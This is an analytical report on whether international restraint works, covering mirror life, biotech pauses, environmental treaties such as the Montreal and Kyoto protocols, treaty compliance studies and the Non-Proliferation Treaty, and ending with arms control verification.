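Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Human immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about these dangers (CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

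Some scientists are pushing for a ban or strict limits on mirror life research, Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*. Their call came unusually early. Scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, according to Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. Almost everyone in the field seems to agree that creating it would be a bad idea, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that prevention is proving difficult. One problem is deciding what to ban, because individual mirror molecules are harmless and could lead to better medicines. A rule against only the finished organism would allow work on those molecules, but would also let scientists develop many of the organism's parts.

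### Does biotechnology show that restraint works?

Biotechnology offers only modest evidence that rules can hold back a technology people want. Most of the lasting restraint has been on things that few people wanted to do or that were very hard to do.

No worldwide treaty bans human reproductive cloning, yet no one is known to have cloned a human being. National laws and medical ethics probably helped prevent it, but the technique is also inefficient and dangerous. Scientists made 277 attempts to produce Dolly, the sheep cloned in 1996. Two decades later, a Chinese team cloning monkeys transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells and got two live births. Few parents would accept those odds when other fertility treatments are available.

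Companies had a clear commercial motive to sell sterile seeds, but the international recommendation on them came too late to explain why companies held back. Monsanto, then the best-known company in the field, promised in October 1999 not to sell such seeds, after protests from farmers and campaigners. The recommendation, which governments agreed on seven months later, may have made that promise harder to abandon.

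The halts were short where scientists strongly wanted to continue. The recombinant DNA pause lasted seven months. The flu pause began in January 2012, after teams in the Netherlands and the United States had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The scientists planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year for governments to set rules. The American funding pause lasted three years and two months. Each time, most of the work could resume under new safety rules or reviews. The pauses succeeded if their purpose was to gain time to write those rules, but they are poor evidence that a long halt would hold.

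The limited use of heritable genome editing is harder to explain by low demand alone. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so the medical need is small, but some parents might also pay to choose other traits. Technical problems are also a barrier. In June, the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reported that a recent method appeared to avoid the extensive damage of earlier experiments but still caused unintended changes and left some embryos with a mixture of differently edited cells. Neither technical problems nor professional disapproval stopped He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018.

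National bans seem to restrain companies that want to operate legally. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way round the federal prohibition. A company would not need such a plan if the federal ban had no effect. But another country could attract the same company with looser rules, and outside the Oviedo Convention no treaty clearly prevents this. If editing becomes reliable and the national bans still hold, that would be much better evidence for restraint than the seven-month pause of 1974.

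## How often have proposed environmental treaties been adopted, and which ones failed?

Governments have concluded about 3,000 environmental treaties, many times the number of arms control treaties. Of 13 well-known environmental proposals that are old enough to judge, 11 led to an agreement. Only three of those agreements are binding, remain in force with their main limit intact, and include the countries that matter most.

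### Counting the treaties

The fullest record is the International Environmental Agreements Database (IEADB). The political scientist Ronald Mitchell ran it from 2002 until 2024, when Université Laval in Quebec took over, according to IEADB's *The IEA Database Project*. It covered nearly 3,000 treaties in March 2025 (Université Laval, 2025). The total depends on how the curators classify borderline cases. IEADB's *IEA Database Version Release Notes* list more for early 2017, with 1,275 multilateral agreements and 2,108 bilateral ones.

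These totals are not success rates. According to IEADB's *Definitions*, the database lists signed agreements that states intended to be legally binding, including some that never entered into force and others that have ended. It leaves out declarations, as well as proposals that never became treaties, such as the failed forest convention of 1992. It also counts each amendment as a separate agreement, so a few frequently amended treaties add a great deal to the total. Giguère and Morin (2025), in *The Evolution of Biodiversity Conservation Agreements*, found that the whaling convention has had 72 amendments since 1948.

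No one seems to have published the share of environmental treaties that are in force. The 77 to 81 percent for older UN and inter-American treaties is probably a fair guide, since many environmental treaties go through the same steps.

Governments now conclude fewer environmental treaties than they used to. A study by Justine Veilleux and Jean-Frédéric Morin, summarised in IEADB's *Research notes*, found that the decline began more than a decade ago and has become steeper. Giguère and Morin report a similar change within conservation treaties, where the number of amendments fell by 85 percent between the early 2000s and 2024. Members increasingly rely on decisions made at their regular meetings, and these decisions are usually not binding. A success rate based on the 1980s and 1990s may therefore be too high for a treaty proposed today.

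### Problems without a treaty

Political scientists use the term "nonregime" for a subject on which governments have made no agreement. In *Science and International Policy* (2006), Dimitrov objects that research on cooperation concentrates on how agreements come about and ignores the subjects that have none. *International Nonregimes*, a later article by Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, includes deforestation, small arms and information privacy among its examples.

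The article proposes a research agenda and does not count the missing cases. Wilkening (2011), in *Science and International Environmental Nonregimes*, still found few case studies and added one on Arctic haze, a form of air pollution that crosses borders. Even a complete list of nonregimes may include subjects on which nobody proposed a treaty, so it would not be a list of failed proposals.

### Fifteen proposals

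| Proposal | First formal version | Outcome by December 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC controls | 1983: no CFCs in spray cans, limits on other uses | Left out of the Vienna Convention of 1985; Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to a full phase-out | Adopted |
| HFC controls | 2009: phase down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol | Kigali Amendment of 2016, in force since 2019 | Adopted |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1994: rich countries cut carbon dioxide by 20 percent by 2005 | Agreed in 1997 with cuts of about 5 percent by 2008–12; the United States never joined | Weakened |
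| Paris Agreement | 2009: a new protocol with binding emission targets | Agreed in 2015; countries choose their own targets and have no legal duty to meet them | Weakened |
| Forest convention | 1990: a binding agreement to curb deforestation | Non-binding principles of 1992, with no limit on clearing | Abandoned |
| Stockholm Convention | 1997: ban or restrict 12 long-lasting pollutants | Agreed in 2001, in force since 2004 | Adopted |
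| Minamata Convention | 2009: binding limits on mercury | Agreed in 2013, in force since 2017 | Adopted |
| Cartagena Protocol | 1995: importing countries must first consent to living modified organisms | Agreed in 2000; the consent rule exempts crops shipped for food, feed or processing | Weakened |
| Whaling moratorium | 1972: ten-year halt to commercial whaling | Agreed in 1982 with no end date; Norway objected and Japan left in 2019 | Adopted |
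| High seas treaty | 2015: binding rules to protect marine life outside national waters | Agreed in 2023, in force since January 2026 | Adopted |
| Geoengineering decision | 2010: nothing that may harm biodiversity, except small-scale research | Non-binding decision the same year | Adopted |
| Marine geoengineering | 2013: ban listed activities unless a government permits them | Amendment to the London Protocol agreed in 2013, not in force | Adopted |
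| Solar geoengineering | 2024: no use | Resolution withdrawn | Abandoned |
| Plastics treaty | 2022: binding treaty on the full life cycle of plastics | Talks resume in March 2027 | Undecided |
| Shipping emissions | 2025: fuel standard and a charge on excess emissions | Talks resume in April 2027 on a weaker text | Undecided |

Governments adopted eight of the 13 coded proposals with their main limit intact, or 62 percent (95 percent interval 36 to 82 percent). They weakened three and abandoned two, so 11 of the 13, or 85 percent, led to some agreement. If the plastics and shipping talks both fail, the agreement rate will fall to 11 of 15, or 73 percent. Nine overlooked failures would lower the rate from 85 to 50 percent.

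Only the two agreements on CFCs and HFCs and the Minamata Convention on mercury meet the stricter test. Among the rest, for example, the United States has not ratified the Stockholm Convention or the high seas treaty, and the whaling moratorium does not bind the two countries most determined to hunt whales. The moratorium passed partly because the whaling commission can decide by a three-quarters majority, while any member can exempt itself by objecting in time.

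The classification of the Cartagena Protocol is the most debatable. The negotiators kept the rule that a country must consent before it receives genetically modified seeds or other modified organisms meant for release into the environment. But most trade in modified organisms is in crops for food and animal feed, and exporters such as the United States, Canada and Argentina succeeded in exempting those crops from this rule.

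### How the Montreal Protocol worked

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments disagreed about limits for years, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 mainly committed them to cooperate on research. Two months later, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998.

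CFCs were easier to control because a few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, with the American company DuPont alone making about a quarter. Governments could monitor supply at the factory and the border instead of checking millions of refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol defines a country's consumption simply as its production plus imports minus exports.

Substitutes for CFCs were also either available or expected. Many spray cans already used other gases, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Replacements for refrigeration were not yet on sale in 1987, but the large producers thought they could develop them within several years. DuPont supported international limits from 1986. A company with a more expensive substitute stood to gain from a ban on CFCs, as long as the ban also applied to its foreign competitors.

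The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to ban imports of products containing them. A country therefore could not stay out and build an export industry to replace the production that members had given up.

The original protocol let poorer countries delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India wanted help with the cost of new equipment and stayed out. In 1990 governments created a fund, financed by richer members, to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

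The members then tightened the limits several times. They can vote to speed up cuts to a chemical the treaty already covers, which requires a two-thirds majority overall and majorities among both richer and poorer members. The change binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. In 1990 the members replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996. The Kigali Amendment later added HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

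Other chemical treaties can grow in a similar way. In 2025, members of the Stockholm Convention agreed by consensus to add more substances, according to IISD's *State of Global Environmental Governance 2025* (2026). A modest first agreement can therefore expand if its members have an easy way to add to it.

The Montreal Protocol's success may owe less to its design than is usually assumed. An American government analysis from the late 1980s estimated that halving CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country acted, mainly because it would prevent deaths from skin cancer. The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, therefore had good reason to cut them even without a treaty, an advantage that few proposed controls start with.

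### Why states joined Montreal and not Kyoto

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that an environmental treaty has to be self-enforcing because no world government can make a state join or comply. Each state must prefer joining to staying out, and the members must be willing to carry out any punishment they threaten.

A simplified version of Barrett's model, with 100 identical countries, shows why this is difficult. Each country that cuts its pollution bears a cost *c* of 3.5 and gives every country, including those that do nothing, a benefit *b* of 1. If all 100 act, each gains 96.5 after costs. A country that acts alone loses 2.5, so none does.

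A group of *k* countries gains from acting together only if *kb* is at least *c*, which here takes four countries. Each of the four comes out ahead by 0.5. If one left, the other three would no longer gain from acting and would stop, so each member is better off staying. But a fifth country has no reason to join, because it receives 4 by staying out and would receive only 1.5 by joining, after the cost of its own cuts. The treaty therefore has four members and achieves about 4 percent of the possible gain.

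If the cost is 59.5, the same reasoning gives a treaty with 60 members, which achieves 60 percent of the possible gain, but the possible gain is less than half as large as before. Barrett concludes that treaties without a way to punish outsiders attract many members mainly when there is less to gain from cooperating.

Trade restrictions can change this result. Suppose each member's restrictions cost an outsider *t* = 0.1. If *k* members keep up their cuts, another country gains by joining when *tk* is greater than *c* − *b*. At the original cost of 3.5, this requires more than 25 members. Each new member then raises the cost of staying out, until everyone has joined. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol worked this way. The threat to restrict trade was believable because the restrictions also protected members' own companies from competitors that still used cheap CFCs.

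The Kyoto Protocol had no such mechanism. It set emission targets for industrialised countries but none for China, India or other developing countries. In July 1997, five months before governments agreed on the text, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement of that kind. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate for approval, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

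The Kyoto Protocol also gave its members little reason to comply. A country that missed its target for 2008–12 was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus a 30 percent penalty, in the next period. Barrett pointed out that the country could offset the penalty by demanding an easier target for that period, or could leave the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving. The amendment setting targets for the second period did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

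Trade limits would have been harder to use for Kyoto. CFCs went into a short list of products, whereas almost everything a country exports takes energy to make. Restrictions broad enough to be effective would also have hurt the treaty's members, who might not have enforced them.

Barrett's account fits both cases, but two cases are too few to establish which difference between them mattered most. Cutting greenhouse gases was far more expensive than replacing CFCs, and the benefits were further off. Barrett also assumes that governments weigh only their own material costs and benefits. European governments kept their Kyoto targets after the United States had rejected the treaty, which suggests that governments also consider voters' opinions and their own reputations.

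### The forest convention

In July 1990 the leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, called for a global forest convention. They wanted it ready for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, where governments also planned to sign treaties on climate and biodiversity. Those two treaties were ready in time, but formal negotiations on the forest convention never began.

Malaysia and India led the opposition to the forest convention. Their governments regarded forests as a national resource, like oil, and pointed out that Europe and North America had cleared much of their own forest while growing rich. They suspected that the convention would restrict logging in the tropics and require little of northern countries. They also wanted to know who would compensate them for the income they gave up. The G7 governments did not offer enough money to change their minds.

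By 1991, the countries preparing for the Rio summit had given up on a binding forest convention. At the summit they agreed instead on the non-binding Forest Principles, which reaffirm each state's sovereign right to use its own forests and set no limit on clearing them. The table therefore codes the forest convention as *abandoned*. The UN cloning convention also ended as a non-binding text, but it is coded as *weakened* because that text called on states to prohibit forms of human cloning.

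The idea of a forest convention came back several times. Canada kept promoting it, and Malaysia eventually supported it, but by then the United States opposed it. A UN forum on forests considered a binding agreement but in 2007 adopted another voluntary one instead.

Dimitrov offers one explanation, from comparing ozone, acid rain, forests and coral reefs. Governments had good information about how fast forests were disappearing but much less about how one country's losses harmed others, so they could treat most of the damage as a domestic matter. With ozone depletion, the harm to everyone was clear even while scientists still disagreed about how much had been lost.

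Unequal interests are another likely cause. According to *Intergovernmental institutions*, negotiations are easier when the states that cause a problem also suffer from it than when upstream states harm those downstream. Tropical countries would have borne most of the costs of a forest convention, while the whole world would have shared many of the benefits, such as stored carbon and surviving species. A fund could have corrected this imbalance, as one did for CFCs, but it would have had to be far larger. Trade limits were less promising, because most tropical deforestation is for crops and cattle, and much of the timber is never exported.

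### Limits on geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight or adding iron to the ocean so that algae absorb carbon dioxide. Governments have agreed on two limits on geoengineering, but neither is both binding and in force.

The first is a 2010 decision by members of the Convention on Biological Diversity. They asked governments to ensure that, except for small-scale research, no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. The decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

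The second is the 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea. It would ban placing material in the ocean for listed kinds of geoengineering without a government permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only kind listed so far, and governments could permit it only for genuine research. The members adopted the amendment by consensus, but two-thirds of them must formally accept it before it takes effect. Only a handful have done so in 13 years.

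Attempts to go further in the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members meet to discuss environmental policy, have failed. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries proposed a study of geoengineering and how to govern it, but withdrew the resolution after the United States and Saudi Arabia objected. The table leaves out this attempt because it proposed a study rather than a limit. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group on reflecting sunlight. It withdrew that resolution too, after African governments wanted the text to call for no use of the technology and other countries wanted more research.

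The adopted codes in the table therefore overstate how firmly governments have restricted geoengineering. Companies are already working on ways to store carbon in the ocean. *Pollution or protection?* warns that commercial interests could push projects ahead without adequate governance, and notes that lawyers disagree about which methods existing ocean rules allow.

### Plastics and shipping in 2026

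Talks on a plastics treaty began in 2022 with a two-year timetable (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). Governments missed that deadline and again failed to reach a deal in Geneva in August 2025. The twelve days of talks in Geneva produced no progress on the text, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

The main dispute is whether to limit plastic production. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported on 5 December that about 100 countries want the treaty to address production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any cap. The chair of the talks, Julio Cordano, has written a guide for negotiators with optional wording that would exclude production, or just production levels, from the treaty. Environmental groups have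 attacked the guide. Cordano says the remaining differences can be resolved. Formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

Accepting the optional wording would make an agreement more likely, but the proposal would then probably count as *weakened*, because the 2022 mandate covers the full life cycle of plastics. Agreement would still be uncertain, because the European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste.

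The shipping proposal came much closer to adoption. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework that would require ships to use progressively cleaner fuel and charge them for emissions above the limits. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) explains that the United States then threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, and that governments passed a Saudi motion in October 2025 to postpone adoption for a year.

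Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework survived talks in September 2026 largely intact. But the IMO's meeting in London ended on 4 December without a vote, although most countries supported the core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision that damaged unity could make the rules harder to carry out later.

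Governments agreed instead on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) compares with the original:

- The framework had two sets of emission limits, with different charges for missing them. The outline starts with a single set that splits into two later, and gives neither the date of the split nor the new targets.
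- Ships that missed their limits would have had to buy "remedial units", and the money would have gone into a fund that also helped developing countries. Under the outline, companies could instead invest in projects to cut shipping emissions and possibly earn a return.
- The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

Dominguez said the April 2027 talks will deal with the new text and will not reconsider the framework (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). If governments adopt something like the outline, the proposal will count as *weakened*. Island states might say it was already weakened in 2025, since they had originally asked for a flat charge on all shipping emissions and regarded the framework as a compromise.

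IMO members can adopt rules by a vote, whereas the plastics negotiators have in practice worked by consensus, but IMO members still did not adopt the framework. A majority may not want to outvote opponents if they include a country that can punish its members in other ways.

### How long environmental treaties take

Recent environmental agreements took four years on average from signature to entry into force, and those on the oceans took about twice as long, according to a 2024 study by Robert Blasiak and Jean-Baptiste Jouffray cited in *The high seas biodiversity treaty* (Cremers, Rochette and Gordon, 2025). The high seas treaty took less than two and a half years. It opened for signature in September 2023, entered into force on 17 January 2026, and had 145 signatures and 93 ratifications by August (University of Oxford, 2026).

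Eight binding agreements in the table, from the Montreal Protocol to the high seas treaty, needed ratification to take effect and are now in force. On average they took effect about three years after adoption, ranging from 11 months for the Paris Agreement to more than seven years for Kyoto. Ratification thresholds explain part of the difference. Kyoto needed ratification by industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, so the protocol could not take effect without Russia once the United States had refused to ratify.

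Negotiations add several more years. The limits on CFCs entered into force in 1989, six years after the first formal proposal, and those on HFCs took almost ten years. A UN working group began discussing the protection of marine life on the high seas in 2006, nearly two decades before a treaty was in force.

Average times to entry into force also omit agreements that are not yet in force. One is the London Protocol amendment on geoengineering, adopted in 2013, which too few countries have accepted. *Measuring the performance of Antarctic Treaty decision-making* found that one recommendation on environmental monitoring, adopted in 1989, took 30 years to enter into force. Other Antarctic measures never did, because newer ones replaced them or they became obsolete first.

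## Do adopted treaties change what states do?

Some adopted treaties change what states do, but many mostly record what their members already intended to do. Counting adopted proposals therefore overstates what international controls have achieved. The best-studied security treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody can say by how much.

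### Why a good compliance record can mislead

States comply with most of their treaties, even though few treaties punish violators. In the early 1990s a group of scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that punishment is mostly unnecessary. They blamed most violations on unclear wording, a lack of money or skills, or unexpected social and economic change, and recommended consultation, technical help and openness. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that the high rate of compliance is misleading because states choose which treaties to make.

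States may have good compliance records because they agree to easy treaties. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts there and 15 in a district without cuts, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

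A treaty's compliance rate alone does not show whether the treaty changed what states do. Suppose 100 countries consider a ban on some weapon. Eighty have no interest in the weapon and join, while the other 20 stay out and build it. Every member complies, yet the ban has changed nothing. Now suppose the ban persuades five of the 20 to join instead of building the weapon. Compliance is still 100 percent, but the ban has prevented five arsenals.

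Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT agreements were shallow by this measure. The 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, required some cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent by 1985.

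Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff and agree to lower it. If one cheats, the other abandons the deal for a set number of periods. In their model, the threat of abandoning the deal for two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of abandoning it forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

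Trade rules have developed roughly as this model predicts. When governments agreed on much deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made it far easier to punish violations. A country accused of breaking the old rules could block retaliation, but under World Trade Organization rules, retaliation goes ahead unless all members agree to stop it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, was among the most ambitious arms control treaties ever made, but it had no enforcement mechanism and members broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by about 20 percent.

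The argument applies only where states can gain by cheating. Governments that agree on which radio frequencies to use, for example, have little reason to break the agreement, so it is unsurprising that they comply without punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument would fail if most important treaties were like this. Treaties that limit weapons are usually different, because a state that cheats may gain a military advantage.

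### The 2022 meta-analysis

The broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve is a 2022 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman explains that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically, and pooled the results of the 82 they judged higher quality.

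Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. The pooled results showed no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* adds that some treaties may have done harm. For instance, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour.

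Among treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four optional features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results, which fits the argument about depth. The researchers had planned this comparison in their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, rather than simply searching the data for a pattern. But states may add enforcement mainly to treaties they already take seriously, in which case the penalties would explain only part of the difference.

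Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found the largest changes, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman and Poirier think that negotiating and signing a treaty influences governments more than its legal force does. But governments may already have decided to change when they sign, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, the date a treaty enters into force is a poor guide to when behaviour changes, as the test ban also suggests.

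The study's title, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, overstates the evidence. States have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, and 224 studies can cover only a small and unrepresentative share of them. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have either not worked or "been insufficiently studied", but a lack of study doesn't show that a treaty failed.

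A study can also miss a real effect because it has too little data. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a general problem in the field. Restricting the analysis to 82 better studies removes some weak research designs but does not add countries or years of data.

The pooling method may also favour trade treaties. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. Four times as much data typically doubles this number, even if the treaty is no more effective. Trade studies often have many thousands of observations, whereas only about ten states have ever had nuclear weapons.

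Statistical problems can also make treaties look more effective than they are. Chilton and Posner warn that trends in human rights data can lead researchers to credit treaties with improvements they did not cause. If more countries ratify a treaty against torture while governments are becoming less repressive for other reasons, the treaty will appear to work.

The results have limited relevance to arms control. The meta-analysis covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out every bilateral US–Soviet agreement. Technology is not one of its six fields, and few statistical studies of security treaties exist. Even for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only 13 studies had examined its link to the spread of nuclear weapons by 2016. If all 13 had been included, they would have made up 6 percent of the 224 studies in the meta-analysis.

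### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear facilities. About 190 states belong to it. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Kaplow calls the treaty's success surprising because it lacks many features of effective international institutions.

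Sceptics such as Richard Betts argue that countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because they already did not want nuclear weapons, so the treaty is a result of restraint rather than a cause of it. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that this is difficult to test because all members have reason to claim they never wanted the bomb. Some never did. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies and then found themselves under inspection. In still others, a later government wanted the bomb but thought leaving the treaty would be too conspicuous.

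Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing them in a given year, while members had a 1.14 percent chance, which is 83 percent lower.

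This is the best statistical estimate available, but the true effect could be much smaller. Matching can only account for what researchers can observe, and governments that want nuclear weapons try to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a smaller one could still shrink it. The few countries still outside the treaty, such as Israel, India and Pakistan, are also unusual, which makes it harder to compare members with non-members.

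Of the 13 studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There have been so few nuclear programmes that reclassifying one or two can change a study's result, so those seven studies are only weak evidence that the treaty has no effect.

### What forecasters expected in the 1960s

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine have them now. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* starts from the gap between his warning and the outcome, and concludes that the treaty probably made nuclear weapons harder to acquire.

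Kennedy was describing a danger, so the gap between his warning and the outcome does not measure the treaty's effect. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given him a more specific forecast a month earlier, saying that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Carl Robichaud names them in a history for the magazine Asterisk.

| Country on McNamara's list | Joined the treaty | What happened |
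|---|---|---|
| China | 1992 | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | Never | Had a weapon by 1967 |
| India | Never | Tested in 1974 |
| South Africa | 1991 | Built six weapons and later dismantled them |
| Sweden | 1970 | No weapon |
| Australia | 1973 | No weapon |
| West Germany | 1975 | No weapon |
| Japan | 1976 | No weapon |

None of the four countries that joined in the 1970s ever built a weapon, while all four that stayed out did. The countries' reasons for joining make this weaker evidence that the treaty changed what they did. Sweden had largely given up its weapons plans before it joined. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and both it and Japan relied on American protection. John Gorton, Australia's prime minister in the late 1960s, wanted to keep the option of a bomb, and Australia ratified the treaty only after a change of government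 in December 1972.

The treaty still made these decisions legally binding, which would have made them harder for later governments to reverse. Robichaud gives much of the credit for the low number of nuclear states to other causes, including security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a growing norm against acquiring the bomb. Some of these depended on the treaty. Sanctions, for example, are easier to justify against a country that has broken a treaty commitment.

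### How much to discount an adopted treaty

The table of arms control proposals has seven *adopted* codes, and we can check each for signs that the agreement changed what states did.

| Adopted proposal | What happened | Change due to the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested only underground from then on | Clear |
| Elimination of intermediate-range missiles | The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles | Clear |
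| Chemical weapons ban | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, by 2023 | Clear |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Fewer countries acquired the bomb than forecasters feared | Probable |
| Complete test ban | Testing nearly stopped, but mostly before the treaty | Possible |
| Moon Agreement | A 1967 treaty already banned weapons and bases on the Moon | None visible |
| Nuclear ban treaty | No nuclear-armed state joined | None visible |

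Three of the seven adopted treaties clearly changed what states did, and two more may have. So while 47 percent of the 15 proposals were adopted, only 20 to 33 percent changed behaviour. To estimate the share of arms control proposals that change behaviour, we should therefore multiply the share adopted by about 0.4 to 0.7. Seven famous cases are too few to support a more precise figure, and even in the clear cases the treaty doesn't deserve full credit. For instance, the United States had already decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed.

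The discount should be small when an agreement binds the states that would have to change and they do so only after agreeing to it. It should be large when the change came before the agreement, as with Monsanto's promise not to sell sterile seeds, or when the agreement is voluntary and unenforced. A review of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House found average compliance of only 53 percent, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre. That figure may overstate the commitments' effect, since companies may have met some of them by doing what they already planned.

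A few treaties can be very valuable even if the average effect is weak. If nine treaties achieve nothing and a tenth prevents a nuclear arms race, a pooled estimate may show little effect, but the tenth could still justify the effort spent on all ten. Negotiators rarely know in advance which treaty that will be.

Even a treaty that only separates willing states from unwilling ones can be useful. Kaplow (2015) argues that several such agreements together reveal what a state intends, which helps others decide how to respond. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, more than three years before its first nuclear test. Other governments had that time to act on the warning, though they failed to prevent the test.

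## Why does verification decide so many cases?

Verification decides many cases because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also weaken the inspected state by revealing its secrets. This problem hardly arises where states can check an agreement with their own satellites and spies. But if they need inspectors, they often can't agree on how much access to allow.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of world output. Two rivals that each build 100 missiles may end up no safer than before, so both would gain from agreeing not to build them. Yet rivals seldom agree, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, Coe and Vaynman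 think a full explanation must also show why states refuse.

Coe and Vaynman's "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" covers all the weapons that states build without limits, including those on which talks never opened. Its title is therefore consistent with the finding that about four in five formal negotiations end in agreement.
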